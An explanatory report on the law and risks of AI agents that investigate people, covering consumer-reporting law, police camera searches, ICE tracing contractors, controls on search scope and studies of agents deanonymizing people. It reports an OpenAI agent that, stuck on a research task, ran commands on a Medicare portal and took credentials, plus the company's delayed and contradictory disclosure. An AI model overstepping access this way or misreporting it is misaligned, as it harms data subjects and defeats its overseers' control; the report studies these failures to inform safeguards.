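Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a dossier is a "consumer report" if it bears on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, and if anyone uses it, expects to use it or collected it to judge that person's eligibility for a job, credit or insurance. It must also come from a "consumer reporting agency," which is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information about individuals for others, normally for a fee. The act can apply even if the information was public. It can cover a profile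 when a recruiter buys it to vet an applicant, even if it would not cover the same profile bought to find an old school friend. Spokeo, a people-search site, paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle federal charges that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without following the act. Its terms prohibited customers from using the profiles that way, but this did not protect it from the charges.

The FCRA does not usually apply to an employer whose own staff run the agent, since the employer supplies no report to anyone else. This is a large gap, because a recruiter who buys findings from a vendor has several FCRA duties that would not usually apply if the recruiter got the same findings by running OpenOSINT on an office laptop.

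Before buying a report, the employer must notify the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. The agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" and must reinvestigate any item the applicant disputes, usually within 30 days. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights. After the rejection, the employer must send a second notice that names the agency. Employers who hire an outside investigator to look into suspected misconduct by staff don't need permission, since asking would warn the suspect, but they must give anyone they then punish a summary of the findings.

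Willful violations cost $100 to $1,000 each, and plaintiffs do not have to prove bias, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026). For a class of 10,000 applicants with one violation each, the total is $1 million to $10 million.

### The suit against Eightfold

Eightfold AI sells software that scores job applicants for employers including Microsoft and PayPal. On January 20, 2026, two job seekers sued it in a California court. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Kistler and Bhaumik, 2026) alleges that Eightfold gathers social media profiles, location data and device activity, then ranks applicants from 0 to 5 by "likelihood of success." The plaintiffs say that employers often discard low-scoring applicants before anyone reads their applications, and that applicants cannot see or correct the data. They want the court to treat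 the scores as consumer reports.

Eightfold denies scraping social media, according to Fortune (2026). The company argued in its motion to dismiss that it makes software for employers' internal use and analyzes information that applicants themselves provide (summarized in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026).

The case depends largely on how Eightfold uses outside data. The plaintiffs quote the company's marketing, which describes analyzing public career sites, job boards and résumé databases. If Eightfold uses that material only to learn what successful careers look like, and then scores each applicant on her own résumé, it can argue that it has assembled no information about her. But 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggested that collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm could count as assembling it. The bureau withdrew that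 guidance in 2025 (Rumage, 2026, *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work*), so the court will have to interpret the statute without it.

The case is now in federal court in Northern California. Eightfold filed its last brief on its motion to dismiss in July, according to *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (MLex, 2026), and an October 1 roundup, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), mentions no ruling. Even if Eightfold wins, the argument about résumés would not help a vendor of OSINT agents, whose reports consist almost entirely of outside information about a named person.

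### Investigator licenses

Most US states require a license to investigate people for paying clients. California's definition of this work includes finding out a person's habits, conduct or whereabouts. Applicants for a license there generally need up to three years' experience and must pass an exam. Staff who investigate only for their own employer are exempt. The Texas statute mentions analysis of computer data "not available to the public," so it is unclear whether someone who reads only public pages needs a license there.

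Legislators wrote these laws for people and firms, and none of them applies straightforwardly to an AI agent. A vendor whose customers run the software themselves is probably selling a tool. A vendor that takes a name and returns a finished report is doing a private detective's work and would be wise to get a license.

Anyone may work as a private investigator in Britain. Parliament provided for licensing in 2001, but ministers never brought that part of the law into force. France and Spain license investigators, and Germany requires them to register and pass a reliability check.

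### Companies as subjects

A company has very little privacy of its own. The GDPR and the FCRA protect only individuals, and the US Supreme Court held in 2011 that AT&T could not claim "personal privacy" under freedom of information law. A manufacturer can therefore have an agent read every public filing and news story about a supplier without telling the supplier.

Money-laundering rules require banks to identify a customer's real owners and check them against sanctions lists. Many banks also search the news for links to crime, which is called adverse-media screening. But using a news story that accuses a director of bribery falls under Article 10 of the GDPR, which restricts the use of data about criminal offences. A new EU regulation, which applies from July 10, 2027, will let banks use such data under certain conditions. It will also let them use AI to decide whether to accept, refuse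 or drop a customer, but only with meaningful human intervention, and the customer may ask for an explanation. A company that screens suppliers by choice cannot rely on those provisions.

Some registers of companies' real owners are no longer open to everyone, because in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that gave the general public access. Journalists and others with a legitimate interest can still apply for access.

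A company's trade secrets can limit what others may observe, even from a public place. In 1970 a federal appeals court let DuPont sue two photographers who had flown over its half-built chemical plant in Texas and taken pictures for an unnamed client. The airspace was open to anyone, but the judges thought it unreasonable to expect DuPont to put a roof over a construction site. The ruling would be a problem for an agent that used commissioned aerial pictures to discover a secret process, but working out a rival's plans from its job advertisements is ordinary competition. Companies can also sue over false reports or breaches of contract.

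### Where reading becomes breaking in

Computer misuse law protects both people and companies. It matters more for an agent than for a human researcher because an agent that is blocked from a page may try another way in. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access without authorization. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that hiQ, a data company, probably did not violate the Act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

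Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter. In 2005 a court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated through a tsunami appeal website, suspected fraud and altered the web address to test the site. An agent does much the same when it changes the number at the end of a link to see whether someone else's document opens. The offense requires knowing that the access is unauthorized, so an operator may have a defense if they never expected such a step, but probably not if they saw it in the log and let the agent continue. Logging in with a password from a data breach is illegal in both countries.

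### "Find out everything" about a job applicant

Suppose a firm with offices in New York and Düsseldorf wants to hire a bookkeeper. A recruiter gives an agent one applicant's name and email address and tells it to "find out everything." The agent returns eight pages, including a local newspaper's report of a fraud conviction, photographs from a union march and a post on a pregnancy forum.

In New York, the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies if a vendor ran the agent. In that case, the recruiter should already have the applicant's written permission and must show her the report before rejecting her because of it. If the recruiter ran the agent, the act probably does not apply, but other laws do. New York City generally forbids employers from looking into criminal records before making a conditional offer. If the agent also scores applicants, the city requires an annual independent bias audit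 and ten business days' notice to candidates. Mills reports that the city began issuing real fines in 2026, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

Federal law forbids rejecting the applicant for her union activity or pregnancy. The recruiter now knows about both, and if the applicant is turned down and sues, the eight pages will be evidence against the firm. The vendor may be a defendant too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June 2026 a federal judge allowed California discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, whose software screens applicants.

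The closest precedent involves a state university in Düsseldorf that was hiring a lawyer. According to Reed Smith, an official searched an applicant's name before the interview and found a fraud conviction. GÖRG's *Background checks during the application process* explains that the courts accepted the search because the university had a specific reason for it. But the applicant won €1,000 because the university had not told him what kinds of data it had collected, so he could not respond. The Federal Labor Court upheld the award in June 2025. According to HÄRTING, he had asked for at least €4,000 more but did not get it.

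Wanting to know "everything" is too broad to count as a specific reason for a search. A fraud conviction is relevant to a bookkeeping job, but the firm would still need a legal ground under Article 10 of the GDPR to use it. The firm has no apparent ground for keeping the union photographs or the forum post. It must notify the applicant under Article 14 that it holds her data, and she can demand a copy. A person must make the hiring decision. From December 2027, the AI Act will treat software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. The developer's usage policy may also prohibit the search.

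The recruiter could ask for much less. Once the firm has made a conditional offer and told the applicant about the check, it could have the agent confirm that she holds the accounting qualification she claims and that no professional body has struck her off.

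## Keeping the search within its purpose

Scope creep is the spread of an investigation, or of the data it produces, beyond what someone first authorized. It can happen even when the investigation starts lawfully. For example, an agent asked to check a bookkeeper's accounting qualification might also report on her sister's divorce. Scope creep can involve new purposes, people or sources, or a longer period, and a control that stops one of these may not stop the others.

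Human investigators drift too, but the cost of the work stops them sooner or later. With an agent, somebody has to set that limit.

### New purposes for old data

Flock's cameras record the license plate of every passing car. Police departments typically keep the records for 30 days, and many let departments in other states search them. Cities mostly bought the cameras to find stolen cars and solve local crimes. To run a search, an officer enters a reason, often just a word or two, and Flock's system logs it. Journalists and campaigners have obtained many of these logs through public records requests and counted the reasons.

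In less than a year, police around the country ran more than 4,000 searches for federal agencies or with an apparent link to immigration, according to logs from Danville, Illinois. *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) describes how the discovery in May 2025 that local officers were searching nationally on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) added to opposition in many cities. An Illinois state audit then found 262 immigration-related searches of one suburb's data in about three months, although state law forbids sharing license plate data for that purpose.

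The largest count of protest-related searches comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In November 2025 it analyzed more than 12 million searches run over ten months by more than 3,900 agencies. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests, and officers had often typed only "protest." Some of these searches may have concerned real crimes, such as vandalism during a march.

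In the best-known abortion case, a sheriff's deputy in Johnson County, Texas, ran a single search of more than 83,000 cameras across the country in May 2025, giving the reason "had an abortion, search for female." Flock and the sheriff said that the woman was missing and that deputies were worried about her safety. Records EFF obtained contradict this account, according to Techdirt's *Flock Safety & Texas Sheriff Claimed License Plate Search* (2025). Deputies had opened a death investigation over the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. They may have been worried about her too, but the public explanation left out the criminal inquiry.

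The protest searches make up fewer than one in 10,000 of those EFF examined, but the total number of searches is large. Have I Been Flocked?, a website that collects the logs, now holds about 243 million searches involving 4.7 million plates. The count of protest searches also leaves out any for which the officer typed "investigation" instead of the real reason, so the true figure is probably higher.

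Flock replies that each police department owns its data and decides whom to share it with, and that the logs let the people responsible catch misuse. In 2025 the company began blocking searches that mention immigration or abortion in some states that forbid such searches, though officers can avoid the block by leaving those words out. It also paused trial programs with two federal agencies. Flock has a fair point about the logs, since nobody could have counted these searches without them. But a resident whose city bought cameras to find stolen cars had no say in a search by a deputy a thousand miles away.

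### From the subject to relatives and friends

Skip tracing means finding people who have moved or do not want to be found. Debt collectors and bail agents have long paid for it, and ICE now buys it on a large scale to locate immigrants it wants to deport. 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents* reports that one of ICE's suppliers, AI Solutions 87, claims its AI agents speed up finding people and "mapping their entire network," which includes relatives and other associates.

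In December 2025 ICE gave the company a two-year contract worth up to $48,491,250. HigherGov (2025), a database of government contracts, listed no orders under the contract when it last updated the entry on December 16. 404 Media reported payments of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The wider program has grown quickly. In October 2025 ICE proposed giving each contractor 10,000 names, followed by further batches of 10,000. By late November the plan allowed up to 50,000 cases a month, and ICE had dropped an overall spending cap of $180 million, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE proposes private "bounty hunters"*. In August 2026 ICE placed $57.1 million in new orders with 14 companies, averaging about $4 million each and roughly triple the first orders. The project gives no breakdown by company, so AI Solutions 87's share is unclear. There is also no public count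 of how many people the company's agents have found, or how often they found the wrong person.

ICE has not disclosed how the software works or what data it uses. Biometric Update's *ICE’s contracting trail shows the rise of automated immigration enforcement* concludes from the contract and marketing material that the software is a tool to speed up analysts' work and does not operate independently. The article also warns that network mapping can put relatives, roommates and casual acquaintances into an enforcement file even if they have done nothing wrong.

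The number of such people grows very fast. Suppose that a subject has 50 contacts and each of them has 49 others. One step from the subject there are 50 people. Two steps away there are up to 50 × 49 = 2,450 more, which makes 2,500 in all. A third step adds up to 2,450 × 49 = 120,050. If everyone has *n* contacts, the total within two steps is at most:

*n* + *n*(*n* − 1) = *n*²

Doubling the number of contacts quadruples the number of people within two steps. The real total is lower because a person's contacts tend to know each other. If 60% of the people at the second step were duplicates, there would be 1,030 people within two steps instead of 2,500. For one batch of 10,000 names, the upper limit is 500,000 people within one step and 25 million within two. Nobody outside ICE and its contractors knows how many steps the agents take.

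A search limited to two steps from its target can still collect a great deal of data. In 2015, Congress limited the National Security Agency (NSA) to phone records within two steps of a target. In 2018, the agency had 11 targets under that program and collected 434 million call records, many of them duplicates, covering about 19 million phone numbers.

### From open pages to closed systems

The clearest case of an agent moving into new sources comes from a research task on medicine spending, not an investigation of anyone. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that only its staff could use. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarizes the company's account, OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The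 model had trouble finding the figures.

An OpenAI model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents released in parliament, recounts that the model turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI says the model ran commands on the portal, retrieved internal files and credentials along with spending statistics, and wrote files to the server, but did not access any individual's records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologized and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites in ways they "were not authorised to."

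Whether the agent broke in is disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no password. The agent may have simply followed the site's directions, which is a good explanation of how it reached the statistics. But guest access does not explain the commands and credentials that OpenAI described a few days later. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's logs, which could settle the question.

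The problem seems to go beyond one badly configured website. Martin also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that agents it linked to OpenAI had used real attack techniques on other sites in May and June, again while looking for ordinary data. In October, OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

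No supervisor would have thought a question about skin medicines risky. The trouble began when the figure was hard to find, and investigating a person nearly always involves looking for something that is hard to find. An agent looking for someone's current address has as much reason to try to get into another system as one looking for a statistic, and that system may hold medical or bank records.

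### Investigations that do not end

John Catt, a peace campaigner from Brighton, England, often went to protests against a local arms factory. Some of the other protesters were violent, but Catt was not and had no criminal record. From 2005 to 2009 the police entered his attendance dozens of times in a database on domestic extremism, and they later refused to delete the entries. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2019, when Catt was 94, that keeping them violated his right to private life. The judges accepted that the police had had grounds to collect the information, but objected to their keeping it with no definite time limit.

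An investigation can also last too long because the monitoring continues. Maass (2026) explains in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* that a "hotlist" compares each passing plate with a list of wanted vehicles and alerts the police to a match, whereas an ordinary plate search shows where a car has already been. With an immigration hotlist, cameras that a town put up to find stolen cars check every passing plate for as long as the list is switched on, without an officer having to decide to search again.

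ICE wants something similar for online information. In procurement documents from 2025, it sought platforms capable of "continuous monitoring and alerting" across large populations, according to Biometric Update. An agent suits this well because it can repeat last month's searches and report only what has changed. The subject may stop being relevant within a month, but the monitoring continues unless someone notices and ends it.

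### The case for searching widely

Investigators have a serious argument against narrow limits. Groups commit many crimes, and the person police identify first is often the least important member. Police can trace a courier to a dealer only if they look at whom the courier calls. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the network analyst Valdis Krebs used press reports to show that all 19 hijackers were within two steps of two men whom the CIA had suspected since early 2000.

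Krebs drew his map after the attacks, when he knew which names belonged on it. An analyst in 2000 would have seen the same two men among landlords, classmates and fellow worshippers, with nothing to distinguish the other 17. The problem gets worse with each step outward because accomplices make up a smaller share of the people searched. Suppose that a subject has five accomplices among his 50 contacts and five more among the 2,450 people one step beyond them, and that an agent recognizes 80% of accomplices and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. At the first step, it flags four accomplices and about one innocent person, so about four in five flags are correct. At the second, it flags four accomplices and about 49 innocent people, so only about one flag in 13 is correct.

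The version of the NSA's phone program that collected two steps of contacts cost about $100 million over four years. A federal privacy board reported in 2020 that the program had only twice given the FBI information the bureau did not already have, and that one of those cases led to a new investigation. The program looked for terrorists, who are very rare, and a search around a known drug gang would surely do better. Even so, its results are poor support for routinely collecting two steps of contacts.

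A better method is to widen the search one link at a time. In the example, an investigator who extends the search only from the five people the agent flagged at the first step adds at most 245 people instead of 2,450. If other evidence first clears the one innocent person among the five, the maximum falls to 196. The investigator will miss an accomplice whom only an unflagged contact knows. That risk may be too great in a kidnapping, but in most cases there is time to go back and search from the unflagged contacts.

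An immigrant with no lease in his own name may be living with his brother, so an agent trying to trace him will often fail if it is barred from looking at relatives. That justifies looking up the brother's address, but not reading the brother's posts, listing his friends or checking his immigration status. Mapping the "entire network" goes well beyond what the agent needs to find the immigrant's address.

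### Controls and how they fail

**A written purpose** is the easiest control to put in place, and the others depend on it. It works only if it is specific enough for a reader to tell when a search falls outside it. "Find the current address of the person named in this court order" is specific enough, but "protest" is too vague. Even a precise purpose doesn't restrict how an agent searches. OpenAI's model had a narrow, harmless question to answer and still got into the server's files.

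Purposes and access rules can also change after the public has accepted them. *Who Gets to Search Flock Cameras?* (2026), by DeFlock The USA, a group that campaigns against the cameras, describes a courtroom discussion of changes to the rules on access to Flock data. Writing a purpose into a contract or a local law protects people better than leaving it in a policy that the police or the vendor can rewrite.

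A limit on how many steps a search may go from its subject is easy to state, and ordinary software can enforce it if the file records each name's distance from the subject. The limit is weak when a contact knows many people. An immigration lawyer or a pastor may be one step from the subject and one step from hundreds of people who have never met him. The limit also fails if an investigator makes an associate a new subject, because the count then restarts from zero. To prevent this, the operator should treat every new subject as a new investigation, with its own reasons and approval. The operator also has to define what counts as a contact, because two people who have exchanged calls for a year have a connection that two followers of the same football club do not.

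**A list of permitted sources** should be built into the software around the model, so that a request to any other site fails. A line in the agent's instructions is weaker, since the model may interpret it loosely when it gets stuck. Even a well-enforced list would not have been enough in the Medicare case, because the portal was a public website for the kind of statistics the model needed and a careful operator would have included it. The list must therefore also specify what the agent may do at each source. For most investigations, reading pages and filling in ordinary search forms is enough. The software can block the agent from sending commands, uploading files or using any password it finds.

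Data brokers are another gap in lists of permitted sources, because a single permitted broker may sell records from hundreds of places. ICE's tracing contractors work from exported case files and have no direct access to the agency's systems. This protects government data from the contractors but does little to protect the people they trace, because the contractors may also use commercial databases, online research and in-person visits.

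An expiry date should stop the agent and start the deletion of what it collected about people who turned out to be irrelevant to the investigation. Most systems can stop the agent on time. Deletion is harder because by then the report has gone into a case file, an email and perhaps another agency's database. Flock's 30-day limit, for example, does not apply to an officer's screenshot. Similarly, ICE's ordering period with AI Solutions 87 ends in December 2027, but that is only the deadline for new orders and does not by itself require anyone to delete files. The operator can limit the copies by leaving relatives and bystanders out of the report unless a finding depends on them.

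**Approval for extensions** means that a person must agree before the agent widens its search, but that person may approve every request. After two weeks an agent will have produced some new name that looks promising, and a supervisor may later have to explain refusing to pursue it but won't be asked to explain approving it. Bonuses add to the pressure. ICE's tracing contracts pay them for locating people, so a contractor who asks for more time or data has a financial interest in the answer. The approver should come from outside the team and should see how many bystanders the agent has already looked up. An organization can also check how often its approvers refuse, since approvers who have granted 200 requests in a row are probably not reading them.

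**An outside audit of the logs** revealed the Flock searches to the public, and it is the only one of these controls that can show that the others have failed. It comes too late to protect people whose records an officer has already read. It also depends on what the logs contain. An auditor who only counts the typed reasons will catch officers who admitted an improper purpose but miss those who concealed it, so it is better to pick searches at random and ask for the case file behind each one.

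The auditor should not be the organization that ran the agent. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by August 12, almost two months after it happened, during a review of billions of runs. On September 10, OpenAI told the Australian government by email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, the company said that the model had retrieved some. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the parliamentary inquiry that without the email the breach "might not have been discovered." A person whose medical file an agent had opened would depend on the same kind of disclosure to learn about it.

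## Finding and naming the right person

If an agent starts from the wrong person, limiting how far its search may spread protects nobody. An agent that picks the wrong Maria Lopez and stays within one step of her is still investigating a stranger.

An investigator may have an account and need the name of the person behind it, as when police want to know who posted a threat. In other cases the investigator has a name and needs to find which accounts and records belong to that person, as when an employer checks an applicant. Researchers have tested agents on both tasks, though mostly on people who are easier to find than average.

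### From an anonymous account to a name

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an agent descriptions of online accounts and asked it to identify the owners by searching the web. They needed to know the owners to score the answers, so instead of truly anonymous accounts they used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, personal websites, usernames and anything else that would reveal the person in a single search, but left in universities, places, hobbies and the names of colleagues.

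The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. It gave no name for the others, except for one case missing from the published counts. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, and the researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours. They described the agent only in outline so that others could not easily copy it.

Results on Reddit were more mixed. Of 25 users of academic forums, the agent named 13 correctly and five wrongly. Of 36 people who had asked for career advice, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. The career posts were mostly about software work in general, which left the agent little to search for once the employers and project names were gone.

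The team also tried the agent on people who were meant to be anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The researchers chose the 33 who had talked about their past research, and the agent proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers had no answer key, so they checked the names by hand and judged nine to be right. In the other two cases, the interview contradicted something in the named scientist's record.

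Lermen and his co-authors warn that their Hacker News profiles are probably easier to identify than most, because someone who links to a LinkedIn page may not care much about anonymity and may reveal more in ordinary posts. They accept that the 67% may be too high for other people, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often about an average profile. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, since the agent named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News profiles, 3% of the career posters and 20% of the academics. The Reddit samples are small, but an investigator should not assume that an agent's error rate on one group will hold for another.

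### How the matching works

It is hard to tell which part of a web agent's work produces its results, so the team built a separate system that matches people between two fixed lists. It takes a LinkedIn profile and looks for the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The researchers ran it on 987 profiles, all of which had a match on the list. It has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model turns each user's posts into a short biography.
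2. **Search.** Software converts each biography into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then picks the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** One model chooses the likeliest of the 100 accounts or rejects them all. A stronger model then compares the chosen account with the profile in detail.
4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the system reports only matches above a cutoff. A higher cutoff produces fewer matches and fewer mistakes.

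When the researchers set the cutoff so that 99% of the reported matches were right, the search stage alone found 4.4% of the people. Adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1%. An older method, which they adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

The reasoning stage helps so much because many people have similar biographies. A search for a Python programmer in Leeds who plays chess may return dozens of accounts with nearly the same score. A model that processes the text of each account in detail can identify the only person among them who moved there from Oslo and used to work in a hospital.

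The task gets harder only gradually as the list of candidates grows. At 90% precision, the system found 68% of the people among 1,000 candidate accounts and 55% among 89,000. The projected figure for a million accounts is about 45%. How much a person has written can matter more. In a test that matched people by the films they discussed on Reddit, the system found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

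### How often a name is right

All 338 people in the Hacker News test had a LinkedIn page for the agent to find. In a real case, the owner of an anonymous account may have no public page, or may have posted nothing that points to one, so the agent's answer deserves less trust than it does in the test.

Suppose that the agent gives a right name for 67% of the people who can be found, and a wrong name for 7.4% of all profiles, whether or not the person can be found. For 1,000 profiles, the results are:

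| People who can be found | Right names | Wrong names | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 670 | 74 | 90% |
| One in ten | 67 | 74 | about 47% |
| One in a hundred | about 7 | 74 | about 8% |

If *r* is the rate of right names among people who can be found, *w* the rate of wrong names and *b* the share of people who can be found, then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *w*)

The agent is the same in every row, and its reports would look equally convincing. A vendor could truthfully advertise 90% precision to a police force, and the force could still get a wrong name more than nine times out of ten. The accuracy figures that prosecutors' witnesses gave for Cybercheck in American murder trials have the same problem.

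Lermen and colleagues also analyze this problem, using separate rates for wrong names when a match exists and when none does. If the two rates are equal, their formula becomes the one above. But they also let the system raise its cutoff as matches become rarer, which keeps precision at 90% but means it names fewer people. They tested this on Reddit users whose posts they had split into an earlier and a later profile. They calculate that if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find about 9% of the people who could be matched.

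A higher cutoff is the right response to a low base rate, but the evidence is weak for the figure that assumes one in 10,000 people has a match. For nine in ten names to be right when matches are that rare, the system could wrongly name only about one in a million of the people without a match. The researchers tested 5,000 such people. Even if the system had made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could be as high as about one in 1,700, and then fewer than 2% of its names would be right. The researchers note that their estimates vary a lot when matches are very rare.

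A buyer should therefore ask the vendor to test its agent on people who cannot be found and to report how often it names someone anyway. The buyer also needs to know roughly how many of its own subjects can be found. An employer tracing a leak among 40 staff members can estimate this because the leaker is probably one of them, but a police force with a folder of anonymous threats usually cannot.

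### Whether the agent knows when it is guessing

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) describes a larger test of web-searching agents, again with known answers. The researchers started with 822 real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives. A language model used facts from these people's web pages to write invented interviews with them. The researchers removed direct identifiers and hid the forum from the agents' searches. They tried 15 combinations of models and settings, and the best five named 47% to 48% of the people.

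An agent in this test could suggest several names for each interview and had to label its confidence in each. With the six strongest combinations, between 18% and 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those labeled "High" or "Very High." A confidence label can therefore be useful, though nobody had checked the "high confidence" in the OpenOSINT demonstration against known answers. But the accuracy of a given label varies between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's "Very High" names were right 97% of the time, but its "High" names only 44%. Without web search, the share of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "Very High" names that were right fell from 99% to 55%. Every interview also had a real person behind it, so even the best labels would be less reliable when the person may be impossible to find.

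Averaged over all the combinations, agents confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but 6% of actors. When agents confidently named someone, they were right 90% of the time for professors and 48% for actors. A professor's employer, field and publications are listed online and together usually fit one person, while dozens of actors share the credits of a single film. Most of the people in these studies are academics, programmers or others with a large public record, so the results are a poor guide to how well an agent would identify a warehouse worker or a teenager.

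Sometimes the right name appeared in an agent's search results, but the agent chose another answer. In 82% of those cases, it named a specific wrong person instead of giving a vague description. In another experiment, the researchers replaced true details in the interviews with false ones. Several agents noticed the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and kept their candidate. The candidate was right in this test, but in an investigation the same habit would let an agent explain away evidence that it had the wrong person.

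Running the agent again catches some of these mistakes, because if it names different people for the same interview, at least one of the names must be wrong. Wen and Li also had an agent search for the people behind 1,250 real interviews from Anthropic, and it named somebody for 72 of them. When they repeated the search, only 42 of the 72 led to the same person in at least three runs out of four. An agent that names the same person every time may still be wrong.

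### Names that nobody asked for

An agent may also identify someone when its operator only wanted a summary. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless analysis tasks involving anonymous records and other records with names. An agent using Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. The researchers also gave a web-searching agent 40 anonymous search histories that AOL released in 2006, chosen because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. It identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources. Identifying the person behind a search history also connects them to any searches it contains about illness, debt or divorce.

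Telling the agent not to identify anyone helps only partly. When Wen and Li added this instruction, the average share of people named correctly fell from 75% to 22% on a sample of their easier interviews. But in 37% of the cases where the agent withheld a name, the right name had already appeared in its search results. An operator who handles an anonymous complaint should expect the complainant's name to appear in the agent's records, even if the report omits it.

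### From a name to a profile

Finding a person by name is easier if the operator also knows where the person works or studies. In an early test, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly from universities, for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, a study of phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password). They used an agent built on GPT-4o to research about half of the participants. The agent usually stopped after reading two to five sources. Its profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, identified the right person but contained little information in 8%, and described somebody else in 4%.

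The participants had told the researchers their university and field of work, so the agent could easily find the right person even if the name was common. Given only a name, it would surely have made more mistakes. The emails it wrote from these profiles persuaded 54% of recipients to click a link, the same share as emails by human experts. The researchers also compiled four profiles by hand, which took them about 23 minutes each.

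In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with a person's name and their employer or university, searches, notes what is missing and searches again. They tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found an average of 96 facts per person in about 21 minutes, and 93% of them were correct. Using GPT-4o, it found 70 facts in about five minutes and was nearly as accurate. Human experts found 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all of them correct. *Profiling for Pennies* puts the agent's cost at under $3 a person.

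An accuracy of 93% means roughly seven false statements in each file of 96. A recruiter would have to check all 96 to find them, which could take longer than compiling the 15 reliable facts by hand. When the researchers asked commercial AI products for the same profiles, the share of correct facts ranged from below 1% for Meta AI's research mode to 92% for GPT-4o with web search and reasoning. The researchers chose the computer scientists for their unusually full public records, to see how much an agent could find.

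Agents have less trouble reading an account than finding the right one. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) reports a test on the social media profiles of 14 people, in which 98% of the facts the software extracted were correct and it missed only 3%. Of the 25 facts it missed, 20 came from the person with the most material. The participants gave the software's inferences about them, such as their interests, an average rating of 4.7 out of 5. So an error in a profile that an agent compiles may well come from using the wrong account. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes an agent that compiles files on scholars, where a mistake about someone's profile page spreads to every publication, grant and summary that follows.

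### Naming the group behind an attack

Hacking groups don't have registration numbers like companies do. Security firms infer that a group exists from attacks that use similar tools and methods, and different firms often give the same group different names. For example, Microsoft uses the name Midnight Blizzard for the Russian group that others call APT29 or Cozy Bear. An agent that doesn't know these names refer to the same group may report it as three groups, or count three articles about it as evidence against three suspects.

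*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle such material, based on the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts. In one task, models read 412 articles about attacks and described the group responsible and how the attack happened. Another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, using criteria that experts helped write. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 3.7 for accuracy on who was responsible and 4.6 on how the attack happened, while GPT-4o scored 1.5 and 3.5. The descriptions of groups often lacked detail. For example, one model wrote little more about a group called WIRTE than that it had links to Hamas, while the experts wanted its history, usual targets and methods.

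The exact scores should be treated with some caution because the published results for o3-mini and a specially trained version of GPT-4o are almost identical on all six criteria for describing groups, which may be a copying error. Both models are also old, and newer ones would probably do better. It is still plausible that models are worse at identifying who was behind an attack than at describing how it worked, because an article usually explains the method but gives only hints about the attacker.

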